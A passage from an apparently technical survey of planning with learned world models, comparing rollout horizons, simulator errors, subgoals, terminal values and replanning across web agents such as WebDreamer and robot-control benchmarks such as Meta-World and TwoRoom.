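| Real steps per task on the three VisualWebArena sites | 3.4 to 5.1 | 4.1 to 5.2 | 9.9 to 13.6 |
| Seconds per task on the same sites | 68 to 88 | 179 to 234 | 749 to 972 |

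On VisualWebArena, the reactive agent completed 41 tasks, WebDreamer 55 and tree search 61. WebDreamer took almost as few real steps as the reactive agent and about a quarter of the time that tree search took. Its lead over the reactive agent is larger in percentage points on Online-Mind2Web, but with 100 tasks per agent, chance could account for part of it.

Some of the improvement could have come from having GPT-4o re-evaluate its own proposals. Gu and colleagues tested this on the shopping tasks by having the scorer rate the proposed actions directly, without simulating them. This did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than the full system. Removing self-refinement also lowered success, which they attribute to noise from simulating irrelevant actions. This fits the earlier point that each extra candidate is another chance for a simulator error to make an action look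 better than it is.

A short horizon prevents simulator errors from compounding, but the first prediction can still be wrong, so the simulator's quality matters even at one step. When Gu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, as the simulator, success on VisualWebArena was 17.2 per cent, no better than the reactive agent's. Training the same model on 3.1 million recorded web interactions raised success to 21.9 per cent.

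### What one-step simulators get wrong

In *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), Chae, Kim and colleagues built another one-step web agent at about the same time and also found that training the simulator was essential. They had GPT-4o-mini attempt 870 invented tasks on the sites of WebArena, a text-based relative of VisualWebArena, and collected about 14,000 records, each containing a page, an action and the next page. A program listed the page elements that each action added, removed or changed, and a language model turned the list into a short description. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to predict that description from the page and the action, and a second model to score the predictions.

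With this simulator, the success rate of a GPT-4o agent on WebArena rose from 12.8 to 16.6 per cent. A tree-search agent that tried actions for real improved from its own baseline of 15.0 per cent to 19.2. Both agents could take at most five actions per task. The simulating agent took 140 seconds per task and the tree-search agent took 748.

On a sample of 200 tasks, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini choosing the actions, the full system succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Scoring the actions without any simulation gave 18 per cent, and using GPT-4o-mini as an untrained simulator gave 17.5 per cent. A simulator trained to write out the whole next page did worst, at 14.5 per cent. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so most of the text this simulator produced was irrelevant to the choice of action.

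Chae and colleagues also inspected 50 wrong predictions. In 42 per cent, the simulator described something that could not be there, such as a product the shop doesn't sell. Another 26 per cent misjudged how a page element works, for example by overlooking old text in a search box that keeps a new keyword from bringing up the expected items. In 24 per cent, the description was correct but too vague to be useful ("a comprehensive layout of various order-related functionalities"). The first group is the most dangerous for a planner. A vague description gives the scorer little to reward, but an invented product that matches the task can cause a useless action to be ranked first, as the made-up button did in the kettle example.

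Another test, by Chae and colleagues, suggests how much a perfect simulator could help at H = 1. They asked GPT-4o to pick the right action from ten. It succeeded 53 per cent of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73 per cent when it also saw the page each action really leads to. Even with perfect one-step predictions, then, this model would choose wrongly in about a quarter of cases, either because it misjudged the pages or because seeing one page ahead was not enough to tell the actions apart.

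### Why a second imagined step made WebDreamer worse

Predicting one page ahead is sometimes not enough, but predicting further ahead did not help when Gu and colleagues tried H = 1, 2 and 3 with GPT-4o on the 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. H = 1 did best and success declined with the longer horizons, though all three settings beat the reactive agent.

To look two steps ahead, the language model must propose a follow-up action on a page it has only imagined. Gu and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the model's tendency, mentioned earlier, to propose helpful actions that the predicted page doesn't offer. If the kettle-shopping agent worked this way, the model might propose "Proceed to checkout" after "Add to basket", which is reasonable. After "Delivery information", it might propose "Order for delivery today", although the predicted page contains only a table of times and prices. After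 "Today's offers", it might propose "Buy now". All three branches would then end with the kettle nearly bought, and the scorer would rate them all as on track.

In terms of the earlier formula, the real gap between the good and bad actions hasn't changed, but the invented follow-ups have raised the worst actions' scores the most. The scores end up close together, so small, arbitrary differences in wording or scoring can decide the choice. Each page description may be reasonable on its own, but the rollout fails because nothing restricts the imagined agent to actions available on the imagined page.

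WebDreamer's short descriptions of what changed on the page may make this worse. In their survey, Li and colleagues report that such descriptions were competitive with full page code for scoring actions at short horizons, but deteriorated fastest as the horizon grew. This is plausibly because they omit the rest of the page, so the model has less to check a follow-up action against.

These results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested WebDreamer with other models on WebArena and on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications, varying H from 1 to 4. WebDreamer improved at first, then levelled off, and got worse beyond two steps, slightly later than in the original test.

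How much WebDreamer still adds when the agent itself is stronger is a separate matter. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it beat the plain agent by one to three percentage points on both benchmarks. On a different set of OSWorld tasks, for which no tutorials were available, Mei and colleagues also tried newer models:

| Success on OSWorld tasks without tutorials | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
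|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 32.3% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
| WebDreamer | 30.9% | 34.4% | 46.4% |
| R-WoM | 35.7% | 39.3% | 49.3% |

WebDreamer was slightly worse than the plain agent with two of these models and half a point better with the third. Moving from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.5 raised the plain agent's score by more than 13 points. A stronger model may already consider the likely result of a click when it chooses, in which case a separate simulation by the same model would add little. The test can't confirm this, and it is only weak evidence about current agents because its newest model dates from 2025.

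### Extending the horizon with tutorials

Mei and colleagues propose R-WoM to address what they see as the cause of the decline. In preliminary tests, they had models choose which of two pages follows an action, the true one or a similar one from the same session. The models were right 77 to 86 per cent of the time. But when the same models wrote a plan for a whole task, only 50 to 65 per cent of the plans matched the procedure in the software's documentation. When the models were given the relevant passage of a tutorial, 85 to 95 per cent of the plans matched. This suggests that the models had learned roughly how software behaves but often lacked knowledge of the particular program.

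The one-step figures deserve some caution. In nearly the same test a year earlier, Chae and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than chance, compared with 81 per cent in the later version. Both teams used 100 examples from WebArena and selected the incorrect page for each example in the same way, so the scores must depend heavily on details such as the prompt, the exact model version or the sampled pages.

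R-WoM searches a collection of tutorials for passages relevant to the task, has a language model rank them, and gives the best ones to the simulator. The simulator writes the whole multi-step rollout in one continuous piece of reasoning, whereas WebDreamer makes a separate call for each step. R-WoM's scorer also ranks the rollouts against one another instead of giving absolute ratings as WebDreamer does, because Mei and colleagues found that coarse ratings fail to separate candidates that all look plausible. Gu and colleagues saw the same failure at longer horizons.

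With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R-WoM succeeded on 38.5 per cent of the OSWorld tasks that had tutorials, compared with 31.2 per cent for WebDreamer and 28.5 per cent for the plain agent. Its success rose up to a horizon of H = 3 and then fell. Hand-picked passages raised success further, which supports the idea that missing knowledge about the software limited the simulator. However, the comparison of horizons changes the tutorials, the rollout method and the scoring together, so it doesn't show how much of the extra step the tutorials account for. The main results also cover only the 87 of OSWorld's 361 tasks for which Mei and colleagues could find tutorials.

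### Stopping where the simulator is unreliable

Using a fixed H assumes that the simulator is equally accurate everywhere. A robot simulator may predict normal walking well and a stumble badly, so a horizon that suits one is wrong for the other. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) therefore vary the length of each rollout according to the states it reaches. Their method, MACURA, builds on MBPO, whose simulator is an ensemble of neural networks trained on different random samples of the same data. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce. MACURA measures this difference at every predicted step and ends the rollout once it passes a threshold.

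The algorithm sets the threshold from the first predicted step of each rollout, which starts from a real state and should be comparatively reliable. It takes the 95th percentile of disagreement among these first steps, averages it over all rounds of training so far, and multiplies it by a scaling factor that the developer tunes for each task. The algorithm also limits rollouts to ten steps, because even small errors add up.

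MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most of the MuJoCo tasks tested and reached better final performance. Its final performance was also often better than that of soft actor-critic, which learns only from real data and so avoids simulator errors. However, the scaling factor had to be moderate. On Humanoid, which simulates a human body, a loose threshold made learning unstable because the policy exploited the simulator. A very strict threshold also made it unstable, and Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the few remaining rollouts were so similar that the agent's value estimates overfitted to them.

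In a later paper, *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025), the same group tried both to make long rollouts more accurate and to stop the bad ones. A prediction can be uncertain because the environment is random or because the simulator lacks data. The usual procedure picks one network at random for each step, so the differences between networks add scatter that the real environment doesn't have, and this scatter accumulates. The new method, Infoprop, treats each prediction as a signal plus noise. It estimates the noise from the disagreement between the networks, removes most of its effect, and keeps a running total of the information lost to noise. It ends the rollout if a single step loses more information than 99 per cent of one-step predictions on real data do, or if the total grows too large.

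On Hopper, Infoprop produced usable rollouts of up to 100 steps, while MBPO's schedule allowed 11 steps at the same stage of training and MACURA's cap is 10. Infoprop's predicted states still stayed closer to those the agent encountered than the predictions of either older method. Infoprop also learned at least as well as MACURA on several tasks and clearly better than MBPO. But learning improved much less than rollout length did, and it became unstable on Humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues blame the learning algorithm, because long rollouts quickly change the mix of data the agent trains on, and its value estimates probably overfit. Something similar may explain why 200-step rollouts did worse than short ones on Hopper even though the simulator could still predict that far.

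Both methods depend on disagreement among the networks, so they miss any mistake that all the networks share. They also compare numerical probability distributions, and a language model that describes a web page in prose does not supply these.

Bhatia and colleagues adjust the horizon H over the course of training, rather than state by state, using a second learning agent as a controller. At regular intervals, the controller receives information on how much real experience the main agent may still collect, how well its policy is doing, and whether the simulator has been over- or underestimating the real returns. It can then increase H by half, halve it, or leave it unchanged. On Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the average score was −188.9 with no simulator, −166.0 with H = 16 throughout, −170.0 with H = 32, and −160.0 with the controller (scores closer to zero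 are better). On Acrobot, another small task, the scores in the same order were −151.3, −142.8, −148.1 and −130.7. The controller first had to be trained on 2,000 complete training runs on simplified versions of each task, which is a lot of computation for choosing one number.

### When long rollouts stay accurate

Some researchers think that others in the field blame long rollouts for a problem with a different cause. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of rollout in *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*. In a blind rollout, the actions are fixed in advance and the simulator predicts where they lead. In an informed rollout, a policy chooses each action based on the current simulated state.

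They compared the two on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Their simulator consisted of four small neural networks trained on 20,000 steps of random behaviour. In blind rollouts, the predicted path drifted steadily away from the true one, and even their best simulator's predictions did not stay close for hundreds of steps. In informed rollouts, the difference stayed small for every version of the simulator except one from very early in training.

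The policy's corrections explain the contrast. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that the pole leans slightly to the left. A fixed sequence of actions doesn't respond to the lean, so the error carries over into the next prediction and grows. A balancing policy moves the cart to the left and brings the simulated pole upright again, just as it would correct a real lean. The simulated and real paths both keep returning to the same place, so small differences shrink as they did in the previous section's bowl, but here the policy makes them shrink.

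Wissmann and colleagues then used informed rollouts of 1,000 steps to estimate how much reward a policy would earn. The typical error was 3.9, compared with 26.1 for a standard method that learns value estimates from the data without a simulator. When they also used these rollouts to improve the policy, 23 per cent of training rounds produced a policy that never dropped the pole in testing, compared with 4 per cent for the simulator-free method. Neither comparison includes short rollouts, so the results show that long rollouts can work but not that they work better than short ones. Cart-pole is also a very simple task with a clear point of balance to return to.

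The MBPO experiments independently support the distinction. Janner and colleagues recorded 450 steps of a hopping robot's actions and replayed them in the simulator 1,000 times. The predictions spread out until the hopping rhythm was hardly recognisable. But when the policy chose its actions as it ran in the simulator, its total reward closely matched its reward in the real environment.

Planners differ in whether their rollouts are blind or informed. The cross-entropy method, which Tian and colleagues studied, searches over fixed sequences of actions, so all its rollouts are blind. WebDreamer at H = 2 is supposed to be informed, because GPT-4o chooses the second action after seeing the first prediction. But GPT-4o often proposed actions that the predicted page did not offer, so its choices depended more on the goal than on the simulated state. Even a planner that does respond to the simulated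 state will click a button that exists only in the simulation. Responding to the state can keep a simulated pole upright, but it cannot correct for a page that the real site would never show.

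## What a short horizon gives up and how it can be recovered

Keeping H small limits simulator errors, but it also limits how far ahead the planner looks, which would be a cost even if every prediction were perfect. If the simulation ends before the goal is in reach, the planner has to score its candidates by their predicted states partway there.

### Goals beyond the last imagined state

Suppose a robot needs 30 steps to put a block on a shelf, but its planner simulates only five. No candidate action sequence finishes the task in five steps, so all of them end far from the goal and score about the same. A good candidate may even score worse than a useless one, because the robot may first have to move its hand away from the shelf to grasp the block, and a planner that rewards closeness to the goal penalizes that move.

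A short horizon also makes simulator errors more harmful. When the goal can't be reached within the horizon, even a perfect simulator would give good and bad actions similar scores, so the gap in the earlier formula shrinks and a smaller error can reverse their order. If the task needs a detour, the gap can be negative, and the planner then chooses wrongly even without simulator error.

### A planner with perfect predictions

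Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, separated the effect of a short rollout from the effect of wrong predictions. They built latent simulators on five encoders that others had already trained on images or video: V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, VideoPrism and DINOv2. They kept the encoders frozen and trained a predictor over five-step rollouts to learn how a robot arm's actions change the encoder's features. Each step is two actions of the arm. The main tests cover sixteen tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects.

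Alrasheed and colleagues first tested whether the simulators could be used to identify good actions. From a point in a successful demonstration by a scripted expert, they took the expert's next five steps and 100 random alternatives. They ran each sequence through the simulator and scored it by how close any imagined state came to what the expert saw a given number of steps later, the target distance. They counted a target distance as reliable if, on average, at most 10 per cent of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. They call the largest reliable distance the plannable range.

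With H = 5, the range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the expert typically needed about 33 steps to finish a task and at least 16 (at most 53). On one task, the best random candidate came about 40 per cent closer to the target than the average one when the target was five steps away, but only 3 per cent closer when it was 20 steps away. In a drawer-closing task, about 75 per cent of the random sequences beat the expert's at 20 steps, as one would expect if good actions look like losses. Recordings of a real robot showed the same weakening with distance, and the range there was zero to five recorded steps.

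A predictor with 81 times as many parameters was more accurate but had the same range. Training V-JEPA 2.1's predictor on five-step rollouts instead of single steps raised its range from five steps to ten, but training on rollouts of up to 20 steps did not extend it further.

Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned simulator with the Meta-World environment itself, which predicts every outcome exactly. They kept H at 5 and scored candidates by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. The planner completed 92 per cent of attempts when the target was five steps ahead on the expert's path, but only 41 per cent when it was 20 steps ahead. The learned simulator reached 40 per cent at 20 steps, so perfect prediction raised success there by only one percentage point.

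### Longer rollouts or closer targets

To bring the target back within the rollout, the planner can predict further ahead or aim at something nearer. Alrasheed and colleagues compared the two approaches on all sixteen tasks, with 20 attempts each, using V-JEPA 2.1. In every row of the table except the last, the planner aimed at an image of the completed task. The planner without feedback observed only the starting scene and then planned from its own predictions. The others observed the real scene and replanned after every step (K = 1).

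| Planner | H = 5 | H = 30, same computation | H = 30, six times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 23% | not tested | 36% |
| Feedback after every step | 30% | 47% | 52% |
| Feedback and expert subgoals five steps ahead | 76% | not tested | not tested |

Feedback added about 8 percentage points at H = 5 and about 16 at H = 30. A new observation corrects the planner's estimate of where the robot is, but a five-step plan still can't reach a distant goal. At H = 30, the planner considered 17 candidates per round of search instead of 100 to keep the computation equal, and it still did much better than at H = 5.

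The subgoals in the last row came from an expert's solution of the same attempt. They helped most, but they were not enough without a trained predictor. In an earlier comparison on four of the tasks, an untrained predictor with the same subgoals succeeded in 0.8 per cent of attempts.

Longer rollouts still suffered from simulator error. On eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead, increasing the horizon H from 5 to 20 with the same amount of computation raised success from 4 to 46 per cent with perfect predictions, but only from 17 to 29 per cent with the learned simulator. Wrong predictions may explain part of the difference, although the two planners also used different scores. Without feedback, the thirty-step rollout reduced success at closing a door from 85 to 35 per cent.

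Longer horizons made WebDreamer perform worse, but they helped here because the latent simulators' predictions stayed useful for 20 or 30 steps. The closed-loop tests cover only one simulated arm, mostly with one training run per simulator.

### A bad score at the end of a good rollout

Alrasheed and colleagues blame the score for the failures at H = 5, because it measures closeness to the target instead of progress toward it. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, tested a similar diagnosis by changing only the score. The experiments used LeWorldModel, a latent simulator, on TwoRoom, where an agent crosses a square arena divided by a wall with a door. The planner imagined 25 actions ahead, in five steps of five actions each. It reached 94 per cent of goals 25 actions away and 26 per cent of goals 100 actions away.

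The simulator could have supported a much longer horizon. Singh replayed recorded actions in it and compared its error with that of a baseline that assumes nothing moves. After five planner steps, the simulator's error was 9 per cent of the baseline's, and after fifteen steps, or 75 actions, it was only 19 per cent.

The score, the usual distance between predicted and goal features, was much less reliable. It rose with the true distance between two positions up to about 80 units, then levelled off, and fell slightly beyond about 120 units, so the planner could improve its score by moving away from a distant goal. Of the 37 failed attempts, 26 ended further from the goal than they started.

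The features contained the information the planner needed, since the agent's position could be calculated from them almost exactly with a simple linear formula. When Singh scored plans by the distance between these decoded positions, success on the distant goals rose from 26 to 88 per cent. Scoring plans with a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two images raised it to 98 per cent. Singh kept H at 5 and did not retrain the simulator in either case.

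The network estimated straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded positions did, but it had learned something about the wall. For pairs equally far apart in space, it estimated about 24 per cent more steps when the wall lay between them, whereas the original feature distance was about 4 per cent smaller. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) shows a similar case in TwoRoom, where a planner guided by feature distance stopped near the wall, while one guided by a learned measure of reachability went through the door.

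Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* that accurate prediction cannot guarantee a good feature distance. Multiplying one feature of a perfectly accurate simulator by ten, and adjusting the predictor to match, leaves the predictions perfect but makes goals that differ in that feature look much further away. Such rescaling can reverse which of two goals looks closer.

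Singh's results come from one simple environment, with 50 attempts per condition. Straight-line distance worked fairly well there because most of the arena is open space. In Meta-World, even the true distance failed at 20 steps because handling objects requires more detours. A planner whose horizon ends before the goal needs an estimate of the remaining work or a nearer target.

### Where subgoals come from

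Subgoals split a distant goal into a series of short problems that the simulator can handle. In the Meta-World test, they came from an expert who had already solved the task, but in practice the agent must get them elsewhere.

A planner can take intermediate goals from old recordings. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested planning with the simulator LeWorldModel in a maze. For goals 200 actions away, the planner succeeded 13 per cent of the time. Doubling the planning horizon H left success at 12 per cent, since the rollout still ended far short of the goal. They then built a map from the simulator's training frames, linking frames that followed one another in a recording and nearly identical frames from different recordings. The planner finds the shortest route through the map to the goal and aims at the frame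 six links ahead. This raised success to 85 per cent without retraining the simulator.

A nearby subgoal also has to be reachable. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, subgoals taken from the shortest route raised success only to 30 per cent for goals 150 actions away. Routes often jumped between recordings, and a typical jump shifted the block by 22 pixels although no recorded push connected the two positions. When Sakib and colleagues penalized such jumps, success rose to 71 per cent. The method depends on recordings that cover the route. If the map contains no route, the planner aims directly at the distant goal, as it did in the approach that originally failed.

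A second learned model can generate subgoals instead. *FF-JEPA* (2026) trains one on successful demonstrations, and *SAGE* (2026) pairs one with a model that proposes actions for reaching each subgoal. But a generated subgoal is also a prediction and may be wrong. *GEMS* (Zhao, Payani and Ding, 2026) notes that a generator averages over many plausible futures, which can blur an object's position. The planner might then simulate every short rollout accurately while aiming for a state that cannot exist.

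The paper's method combines generated subgoals with recorded states. It generates a subgoal, finds the most similar recorded state, and uses that state if the two are close enough. Otherwise, it keeps the generated subgoal. The paper compared this method with planning directly for the final goal, SAGE, and Metro-WM, which takes subgoals from recorded frames, on goals 75 to 150 actions away.

| Success rate | Moving a cube | Push-T | Meta-World (six tasks) |
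|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal only | 17.8% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Recorded subgoals (Metro-WM) | 59.7% | 37.8% | 2.8% |
| Generated subgoals (SAGE) | 68.8% | 61.1% | 31.9% |
| Generated subgoals matched to recorded states | 92.8% | 68.4% | 54.1% |

Even the combined method failed in almost half of the Meta-World attempts. With two cubes to move instead of one, it succeeded 17.7 per cent of the time, while every other method succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

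### Estimating what lies beyond the horizon

A planner can also keep the distant goal and add a terminal value, an estimate of the reward still to come after the last imagined state. The score of a plan is then

r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H · V̂(s_H),

where the r terms are the predicted rewards, s_H is the last imagined state and V̂ is the value estimate. A planner without a terminal value in effect sets V̂ to zero, as if nothing that happened after step H mattered.

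The value estimate can be wrong too. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, introduced a method called LOOP and proved a bound that includes both kinds of error. Let δ be the simulator's worst one-step error, as before, and ε_v the largest error of the value estimate in any state. Let ε_p be the amount by which the search falls short of the best-scoring plan. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max and value estimates between 0 and V_max, the planner's return falls short of the best possible one by at most

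2/(1 − γ^H) · [ C + ε_p/2 + γ^H · ε_v ],

where C = δ · [ r_max · (γ + 2γ² + … + (H−1)·γ^(H−1)) + H · γ^H · V_max ].

C is the simulator's contribution. Its first part comes from rewards that the planner collects in wrongly predicted states, and its second part comes from the planner applying the value estimate to a wrongly predicted final state.

The bound becomes simpler if r_max is 1 and V_max is the largest possible return, which is the effective horizon h. The sums then collapse, and the shortfall is at most

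2γδh² + (ε_p + 2γ^H · ε_v)/(1 − γ^H).

The first term is twice the simulation lemma's bound and doesn't depend on H. A longer rollout therefore lowers the bound on loss from value errors without raising the bound on loss from simulator errors. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the value error by 198 at H = 1, about 65 at H = 3 and about 19 at H = 10. If V_max is smaller than h, the simulator's term does grow with H. The search also has more action sequences to cover as H increases, so ε_p may grow.

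An agent that picked actions by the value estimate alone would avoid the simulator's error term but multiply the value error by 198. With δ = 0.001, that term is 19.8 out of a possible return of 100. Ignoring search errors, planning at H = 3 then has the better guarantee if the value estimate can be off by more than about 0.15. Like the earlier bounds, this one assumes the worst case.

LOOP uses a standard learning algorithm to estimate terminal values from stored experience, and its planner usually looks three steps ahead (H = 3). On simulated robots, the same kind of planner did poorly at that horizon without a terminal value. On a simulated radio-controlled car, planners without a terminal value never learned to drift round a circle, which requires planning further ahead than their fixed horizon allowed.

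The terminal value gives the search new errors to exploit. Sikchi and colleagues tested this with agents that could learn only from a fixed set of recordings. LOOP normally keeps its plans close to the actions of a learned policy. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the policy alone scored 66 and LOOP scored 86. When they let the plans move further from the policy's actions and searched longer, the score fell to 15. The wider search can reach states that the recordings don't cover, where value estimates are often too high.

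*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) showed that a short horizon can work well with a good value estimate. Its agent also plans with H = 3. At each decision, it samples 512 action sequences per round of search and carries out only the first action of the result. It outperformed earlier methods across 104 simulated control tasks with the same settings throughout, including tasks that last 500 decisions. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, the three imagined rewards make up about 3 per cent of a plan's score, and the value estimate makes up the rest.

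TD-MPC2's value estimates are still often wrong. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) found that TD-MPC2 persistently overestimated the return its policy would earn, while *Dream-MPC* (2026) found that it underestimated values in a different set of tests. The errors were much smaller when the agent had planned during training, probably because the planner's random candidates led it to try a wider range of actions.

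A terminal value can be useful even when its numbers are wrong, if it ranks states in roughly the right order. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a row of ten states in which the best policy always moves right. With half the discount factor and no terminal value, the agent became short-sighted and no longer always moved right. When they gave it the values of a random policy, it recovered the best policy. The values of the short-sighted policy did not help, even though that policy collected more reward from the starting state than the random one.

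In the two sets of TwoRoom experiments, the gain from a learned value depended heavily on the simulator. For goals 100 actions away, Sommer and Schilling replaced feature distance with a learned value in a standard planner. Success rose from 13 to 73 per cent with LeWorldModel but went from 52 to 49 per cent with PLDM, another latent simulator. When Singh made the same change using the original developers' release of LeWorldModel, the learned estimate raised success only from 14 to 34 per cent, while decoded positions raised it to 70. The estimator had learned from features of real images, and this version's imagined features differed more from real ones. The estimator's error was 74 per cent higher on imagined features than on real ones. Training it on both kinds cut the gap to 11 per cent, and the 34 per cent success rate already includes that improvement.

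### Letting a policy propose the candidates

Subgoals and terminal values change how a planner scores its candidates. A policy can help by choosing which candidates to consider. In TD-MPC2, a learned policy supplies 24 of the 512 candidate sequences in each round of search. Alrasheed and colleagues used a policy to supply all the candidates.

They used π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot actions. After further training on Meta-World, π0 alone succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts on the sixteen tasks. They then had it propose eight action sequences at each step. The V-JEPA 2.1 simulator predicted five steps of each, and the robot carried out the first step of the sequence whose prediction came closest to an expert subgoal. Success rose to 77 per cent and did not fall on any task. With an untrained predictor, success was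 lower than with π0 alone. On the seven tasks where π0 had room to improve, the learned simulator achieved 82 per cent of the gain from scoring the same proposals with perfect predictions.

Fewer candidates also give the simulator fewer chances to overrate a bad one. In the earlier example, cutting the number of bad candidates from a hundred to eight lowers the chance of a mistake from about 87 to 15 per cent. A policy's proposals are also more likely to resemble the actions the simulator was trained on.

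But the planner can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. When the task was to pull a handle, π0 never succeeded in 20 attempts, and neither did π0 combined with the planner, even when actions were scored in the real environment. On four tasks with new objects or motions, choosing among π0's proposals raised success only from 2.5 to 6.2 per cent. On four close variants of the training tasks, it raised success from 25 to 49 per cent, whereas the ordinary planner, which searched freely with the same kind of expert subgoals, reached 99 per cent. Good actions were available on these variants, but π0 often failed to propose them.

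### Shortening the horizon for the wrong reason

In the Meta-World experiments, imagining fewer steps or training a more accurate simulator would not have helped the planner reach distant goals, though both are obvious responses to suspected compounding error. Planning with H = 5 instead of H = 30 lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points at equal computation, and the much larger predictor had the same plannable range.

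Choosing simulators by their prediction accuracy can also lead to worse planning. Singh compared versions of LeWorldModel and found that one with a one-step error of 0.829 reached 80 per cent of the distant TwoRoom goals, while one with an error of 0.116 reached 26 per cent. The more accurate version had the worse feature distance, which explains the earlier result that more accurate versions of a simulator planned worse over long distances. Once Singh replaced the score, the more accurate version reached 98 per cent.

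Developers can find which part limits a planner by changing one part at a time. They can replay recorded actions in the simulator to see for how many steps its predictions stay useful, then change the score while keeping the simulator and search the same. Replacing the simulator with perfect predictions gives the clearest answer, but this requires an environment that can be returned to an earlier state to try another action, which live websites and physical robots rarely allow.

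A test with easy alternatives can make a long horizon look safer than it is. At H = 20, with the target 20 steps ahead, the expert's actions scored better than almost every random sequence under all five encoders. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the random sequences with slightly altered copies of the expert's own actions. With V-JEPA 2.1, 13 per cent of the copies scored better than the original, and with VideoPrism 35 per cent did. These copies are probably closer to the candidates a planner compares late in its search, when they all look good and small prediction errors can determine which one it picks.

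## Replanning after each real action

Even with a suitable horizon and a good score, a planner sometimes picks a plan that goes wrong in reality. Replanning limits how long the agent follows that plan, because the agent executes only K steps before planning again, where K is less than the horizon H.

### The loop

A replanning agent repeats four steps until it reaches the goal or runs out of time:

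1. Observe the current state.
2. Search for the H-step plan with the best predicted score.
3. Carry out the first K actions of that plan.
4. Discard the other H − K actions, along with all the imagined states, and return to step 1.

A task of 30 actions takes 30 searches with K = 1, six with K = 5 and one with K = 30.

A small K shortens the time the agent acts on old predictions, but it doesn't shorten the rollout. With H = 10 and K = 1, a robot checks its position after every step but still chooses each step by scoring a state predicted ten steps ahead. Errors that build up over those ten predictions can affect the choice.

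### What a new observation corrects

Suppose a robot is heading for a doorway ten steps away, and its simulator doesn't model a wheel slip that pushes the robot 2 centimetres to the left at each step. If the robot carries out all ten steps without replanning, it arrives 20 centimetres off and hits the door frame. If it replans after every step (K = 1), each new plan starts from its true position and steers back toward the doorway. The robot then stays close to its course because the errors don't accumulate, even though the simulator still makes the same mistake at every step.

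An observation also restores information that a rollout loses. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* tested, on a driving task, whether the simulator's internal state still showed where an obstacle was. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.85 for states based on real observations and 0.71 after 15 imagined steps. The planner's measure of uncertainty, the disagreement among several networks, did not reveal the loss.

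Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured how much replanning helps when the simulator stays the same. They used latent simulators released by other researchers, with H = 6 and five actions per planner step. The agent either carried out the whole plan (K = 6) or replanned after every planner step (K = 1). The table shows success over 144 attempts per task for one simulator, JEPA-WM. The small search scores 320 candidate sequences per plan, and the large search scores 9,000.

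| Task | Small search, one plan | Small search, replanning | Large search, one plan | Large search, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze (rolling a ball through a maze) | 61.8% | 89.6% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| Wall (reaching another room through a door) | 27.1% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% |
| Push-T | 12.5% | 36.1% | 67.4% | 68.1% |

Replanning helped in every case, but on Push-T with a large search it added less than one percentage point. The source of the errors probably explains this. Zhang and Li ran the candidates from the last round of small searches for real and compared the planner's ranking with the true outcomes. On PointMaze, the ranking became nearly perfect when they scored the state each candidate really reached instead of the predicted one, so the main problem was wrong predictions, which new observations can make up for. On Push-T, the ranking barely improved, so most of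 the error lay in the feature distance used as the score, and replanning doesn't change how the planner measures that distance.

Replanning also uses computation that could go into a better search. When Zhang and Li gave single-plan and replanning methods the same total number of candidates on Push-T, the single plan succeeded in 70 of 144 attempts and replanning in 52. The benefit of replanning also depends on the horizon. In the Meta-World tests described earlier, feedback after every step helped about twice as much at H = 30 as at H = 5.

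A planner can choose badly and still have a high success rate with replanning. On PointMaze with a small search, the final candidates included a successful sequence in 90 per cent of attempts, but the top-scored candidate succeeded in only 56 per cent. With a large search, the top-scored candidate did no better than one picked at random from the final round. Replanning brought success to about 90 per cent in both cases. Zhang and Li therefore recommend that researchers also report success without replanning, which shows how good the planner's choices are before feedback corrects them.

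### When the same mistake returns

New observations don't correct the simulator, which may make the same wrong prediction the next time the agent is in a similar state. The kettle-shopping agent from the first section shows what can happen, even with K = 1:

| Step | Page the agent sees | Best-scoring action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle | Click "Today's offers" (0.9) | Garden furniture loads |
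| 2 | Garden furniture | Go back | The kettle page loads |
| 3 | Kettle | Click "Today's offers" (0.9) | Garden furniture loads |
| 4 | Garden furniture | Go back | The kettle page loads |

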